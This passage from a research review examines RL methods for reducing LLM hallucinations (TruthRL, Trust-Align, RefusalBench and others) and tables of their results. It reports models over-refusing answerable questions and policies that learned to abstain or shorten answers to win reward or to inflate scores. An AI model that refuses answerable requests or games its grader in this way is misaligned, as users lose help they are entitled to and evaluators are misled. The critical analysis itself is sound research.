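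The drift penalty seems to matter more for length. In an ablation, a weight of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, and raising it to 0.003 prevented this. The researchers don't specify the model, but it was probably the smaller one, which they otherwise trained with the higher weight.

Training largely preserved general skills. The larger model's average over ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following was 61.6 before training and 62.2 after, compared with 59.6 for the VeriScore policy. This is partly because the researchers stopped training if any of these scores fell by more than 10%.

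### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a right answer a reward of 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right was above 50%. They trained the models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other datasets.

In half of the experiments, the policy also received retrieved documents. But the verifier compared the policy's reply with a known answer and didn't check whether the documents supported it, so "wrong" in the results means factually wrong. A correct answer from memory earned 1 even if the documents contradicted it, and a faithful report of a mistaken document earned −1.

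With GRPO, an abstention gets a positive advantage when wrong replies outnumber right ones in the group. Suppose eight replies include three right answers, four wrong ones and one abstention. The average reward is −0.125, so the abstention scores slightly above average. Abstention is penalized only if right replies outnumber wrong ones, although Wei and colleagues describe any group with a right reply as penalizing it. They did find that abstentions became less common in groups with a right reply during training, which makes sense because right replies always get a larger advantage than abstentions.

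The table shows average results for Llama-3.1-8B on the four datasets, as percentages of questions. The "no credit for abstaining" policy received −1 for abstentions as well as wrong answers.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Without documents* | | | |
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| No credit for abstaining | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| *With retrieved documents* | | | |
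| None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| No credit for abstaining | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| TruthRL | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

Without documents, TruthRL's gain came entirely from abstaining, since right answers fell by a point. With documents, wrong answers fell by 35 points while right answers rose by 7 and abstentions by 29, so about four fifths of the gain came from abstaining. Qwen2.5-7B's abstentions with documents rose even more, from 14.9% to 47.8%, while its wrong answers fell from 46.5% to 14.6% and its right answers from 38.6% to 37.6%.

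Wei and colleagues don't label which abstentions were wrongful, but we can roughly estimate their share by comparing the TruthRL policy with the one that always answered. With documents, the policy that always answered was 7.8 percentage points more accurate. If both policies could have answered about the same number of questions correctly, roughly a fifth of TruthRL's abstentions replaced a correct answer. The TruthRL policy abstained on 84.5% of CRAG's hardest questions, but almost no method got those questions right, so most of these abstentions were probably justified.

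TruthRL mainly produced more correct answers on CRAG questions that ask the model to compare two named things, which often lead models to guess. Correct answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9% and wrong ones fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, while abstentions rose by only about 4 points.

The researchers rank methods by a "truthfulness" score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A model that always abstained would score 0, better than untrained Llama with documents (−16.4) but worse than TruthRL (25.6). They also varied the reward for abstaining, which tests how well the threshold predicts what a policy learns. These are the results on CRAG with documents:

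| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 removed seven wrong answers for every right one. After a further increase to 0.5, about 63% of the additional abstentions replaced right answers. This is expected from the threshold, because those abstentions should fall on questions the policy has a 50% to 75% chance of getting right.

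### How a strict verifier produces refusals

Wei and colleagues also replaced the language model that judged answers during training with a simple rule that compares strings. Such a rule rejects many correct answers because of their wording, so answering usually earned a reward of −1. The resulting policy abstained on 96.4% of questions and got none right.

The threshold explains this collapse. If a verifier accepts a share s of right answers and no wrong ones, answering earns a higher expected reward than refusing only when the chance of being right is above 1/(2s). If the verifier accepts 60% of right answers, the threshold rises from 50% to 83%. If it accepts half or fewer, answering never does better than refusing.

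The same problem could affect checks against supplied documents. At HalluGuard's false-alarm rate, a perfectly faithful answer with ten claims passes an all-or-nothing check 38% of the time. With TruthRL's reward values, its average reward would be −0.24, which is lower than the reward for refusing. A faithful answer would average more than a refusal only if it had seven claims or fewer, so the policy would learn to shorten its answers or refuse.

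Other ways of teaching abstention can also make a model abstain too often. R-Tuning, one of the methods that Wei and colleagues compared with TruthRL, fine-tunes a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it never gets right. After training on CRAG, the R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 2.7% for the TruthRL model. TruthRL also reduced wrong answers in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, from 28.6% to 21.0% when the model was given documents, while right answers stayed at about 51%.

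### Training on documents that contain the answer

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used both kinds of check. For the check against supplied documents, they selected 2,000 web texts of roughly 8,000 to 20,000 tokens from FineWeb, a large public collection. A language model wrote a question about each text, such as what effects a decision had or how two things compare. They instructed the model to ask only questions that the text fully answered, so this part of the training gave the policy no reason to learn justified abstention.

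GPT-OSS-120B judges each answer with a prompt closely based on the FACTS Grounding prompt. An answer scores 1 if every claim is supported and 0 otherwise. It then loses 0.2 if the text is garbled or repetitive, and up to 0.2 if it gives little information. A bare answer that passes therefore scores 0.8, and a detailed one scores 1. If the bare answer is certain to pass, adding detail raises the expected reward only if the detailed answer has more than an 80% chance of passing. A refusal makes no claims, so it would probably score about 0.8 too. The researchers also removed the drift penalty.

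They trained Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, a model from Xiaomi, and tested them on the public FACTS Grounding prompts. These are the results for the version of the method they preferred:

| Model | Answers with full support | Claims with support | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, before training | 35.0% | 85.2% | 14.2 |
| MiMo-7B, after | 79.4% | 94.0% | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 47.1% | 83.6% | 8.5 |
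| Qwen3-4B, after | 79.4% | 93.1% | 4.2 |

Much of the improvement came from making fewer claims. If each additional claim reduces an answer's chance of passing by the same factor, cutting Qwen's answers from 8.5 claims to 4.2 would by itself raise the share of fully supported answers from 47% to about 69%, which is two thirds of the gain. By the same calculation, shorter answers account for about 70% of MiMo's gain. Individual claims also became more accurate, but the average number of supported claims per answer fell from 12.1 to 5.1 for MiMo and from 7.1 to 3.9 for Qwen.

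Even the gain in accuracy per claim may be overstated, because GPT-OSS-120B supplied both the rewards and the test scores. An answer with no claims also counts as fully supported, so refusals raise the score. All the FACTS requests can be answered from their documents, so any refusal would be wrongful, but Wang and colleagues don't report how many refusals there were.

They tried two other rewards to encourage detail. The first rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, but it didn't increase the number of claims. The second rewarded answers for having as many claims as the original model's, which made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared.

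The biography tests show how much refusals can raise such a score. They supply no documents, and the judge checks claims by searching the web. The share of Qwen's answers without an error rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but human readers found that the trained model refused about 30% of requests. If all those refusals counted as correct, only about 14% of requests led to an error-free biography. MiMo refused about 20% of requests, and its best version scored 21.2%, so almost all of its answers counted as correct may have been refusals.

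### How the policies learned to refuse

For short questions, which the policy answers from memory, Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore earns more reward on average than refusing whenever the chance of being right is above 10%. The results fit this threshold fairly well. On TriviaQA, untrained Qwen got 33.7% of the questions right, while the trained model got 45.4% right and left about 26% unanswered. On SimpleQA, where untrained Qwen got only 2.7% right, the trained model left about 85% unanswered, and wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%.

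The training data also included mathematical problems, a quarter of which had no solution. The share that Qwen correctly declined rose from 5.5% to 74.2% on a test of unsolvable problems and from 53.9% to 96.5% on a separate set of unanswerable questions. But the researchers used only the unanswerable questions from these two tests, so a model that always refused would score 100%, and the results don't show how often Qwen wrongly declined questions it could have answered.

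Refusing was also the first thing the policy learned. On TriviaQA, MiMo's wrong answers dropped sharply in the first 40 training steps, while its right answers barely increased until later. Stopping training early would therefore produce a model with a much lower hallucination rate that had learned little except when to refuse.

Refusals also depended heavily on the prompt. In another experiment, only half of the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers tested the model without this instruction, it declined none of the unanswerable questions. A refusal rate measured with one prompt may therefore not apply to a product that uses another.

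### When the documents lack the answer

Measuring wrongful refusals and justified abstentions in grounded generation requires questions labeled by whether the supplied documents contain the answer. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) labels a question as answerable if the documents entail at least one claim from the reference answer.

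Trust-Align trains a model on 19,000 pairs of answers. The better answer combines the reference claims with citations if the documents contain enough to answer the question, and is a refusal otherwise. The worse answers are mistakes made by a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, including wrongful refusals and answers to unanswerable questions. Direct preference optimization then makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model.

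Song and colleagues combine refusals, correctness and citations into one score, which makes the effect on refusals hard to see. But their published figures imply the following rates for Llama-3-8B. FRONT is an earlier method for training models to cite their sources.

| Dataset and model | Wrongful refusals (share of answerable questions) | Justified abstentions (share of unanswerable questions) |
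|---|---|---|
| ASQA, prompt only | 98% | 100% |
| ASQA, FRONT | 0% | 2% |
| ASQA, Trust-Align | 32% | 65% |
| QAMPARI, prompt only | 92% | 98% |
| QAMPARI, FRONT | 0% | 0% |
| QAMPARI, Trust-Align | 50% | 89% |
| ELI5, prompt only | 100% | 100% |
| ELI5, FRONT | 0% | 1% |
| ELI5, Trust-Align | 65% | 90% |

The model refused almost every question with only a prompt, but answered almost every question with FRONT. Of the three methods, only Trust-Align taught the model to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, and it still wrongly refused between a third and two thirds of the answerable ones. The definition of answerable may account for some of these refusals, because a model could reasonably decline when the documents support only one of three claims.

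The balance also varies between models. Llama-3.2-3B with Trust-Align wrongly refused only 11% of the answerable ASQA questions, but it refused just 42% of the unanswerable ones. The models needed refusal examples in the training data to learn to refuse. When Song and colleagues removed all unanswerable questions, the two models they retrained answered every question in ASQA.

Two benchmarks test whether general models have this skill without special training. *GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) has 2,366 questions with more than 35,000 retrieved passages, and annotators marked which passages were relevant. For 427 questions, the passages didn't contain enough information for an answer, so a model should decline them. Declining any of the other 1,939 counts as an error. None of the models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, declined more than 31% of the 427.

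Sorodoc and colleagues also adapted the FACTS tests for grounding and eligibility. Gemini 1.5 Flash kept to the supplied passages in 81% of its answers, the highest share. The figure falls to 71% when answers must also address the request, and to 59% when they must rely only on relevant passages. An answer can therefore be faithful to its documents but draw on passages that have little to do with the question.

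*RefusalBench* found that models both answer questions they should decline and refuse questions they should answer. It altered answerable questions and their documents, sometimes so slightly that a model should still answer, and sometimes enough that it should decline. On the single-document version, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. Models that missed fewer refusals tended to refuse wrongly more often (correlation −0.78).

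GPT-4o seems far more cautious in *RefusalBench* than in GaRAGe. One reason may be that the *RefusalBench* prompt lists refusal codes, which could encourage a model to use them. The questions that models should have answered were also deliberately tricky, so GPT-4o's rate on ordinary questions is probably lower than 60%.

When given several documents, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, declined for the right reason in only 47.4% of the cases where it should have declined. Claude 4 Sonnet did so in 73.0% of cases with one document but only 36.1% with several. Letting it reason longer improved its refusals by less than a percentage point. Preference training helped the open OLMo models more, and it more than tripled the seven-billion-parameter model's share of correct refusals.

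### The measurements together

The table shows the change from the untrained model in each training study and lists checks against supplied documents separately. Each hallucination rate has its own unit, so the rows aren't comparable.

| Study, model and test | Hallucination | Wrongful refusals | Justified abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Against supplied documents* | | | |
| Song and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, QAMPARI | No rate given; citation score (higher is better) 20 → 59 | 92% → 50% | 98% → 89% |
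| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, FACTS Grounding | Answers with an unsupported claim: 53% → 21% | Not measured | Not measured |
| *Against retrieved or general knowledge* | | | |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, short questions | Wrong answers on TriviaQA: 66% → 29% | Not measured | 54% → 97% on unanswerable questions |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, biographies | Unsupported claims: 76% → 46% | Not measured | Not measured |
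| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, PopQA | Wrong answers: 71% → 27% | Not measured directly; right answers fell by 2.4 points | Not measured separately; all abstentions 8% → 55% |
| Wei and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, with retrieved documents | Wrong answers: 54% → 19% | Not measured separately; all abstentions 8% → 37% | After training, 84.5% on the hardest CRAG questions |

TruthRL belongs in the second group even though its policy received documents, because the reward compared answers with known facts. The Trust-Align row looks unusual because its starting model refused nearly everything, so training reduced both kinds of refusal. Both kinds were still more common with Trust-Align than with FRONT.

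Of the studies in earlier sections, Gui and colleagues' FaithRL comes closest to measuring all three with supplied documents. It too gave fewer wrong answers than ordinary GRPO, partly because it refused more of the questions it could have answered.
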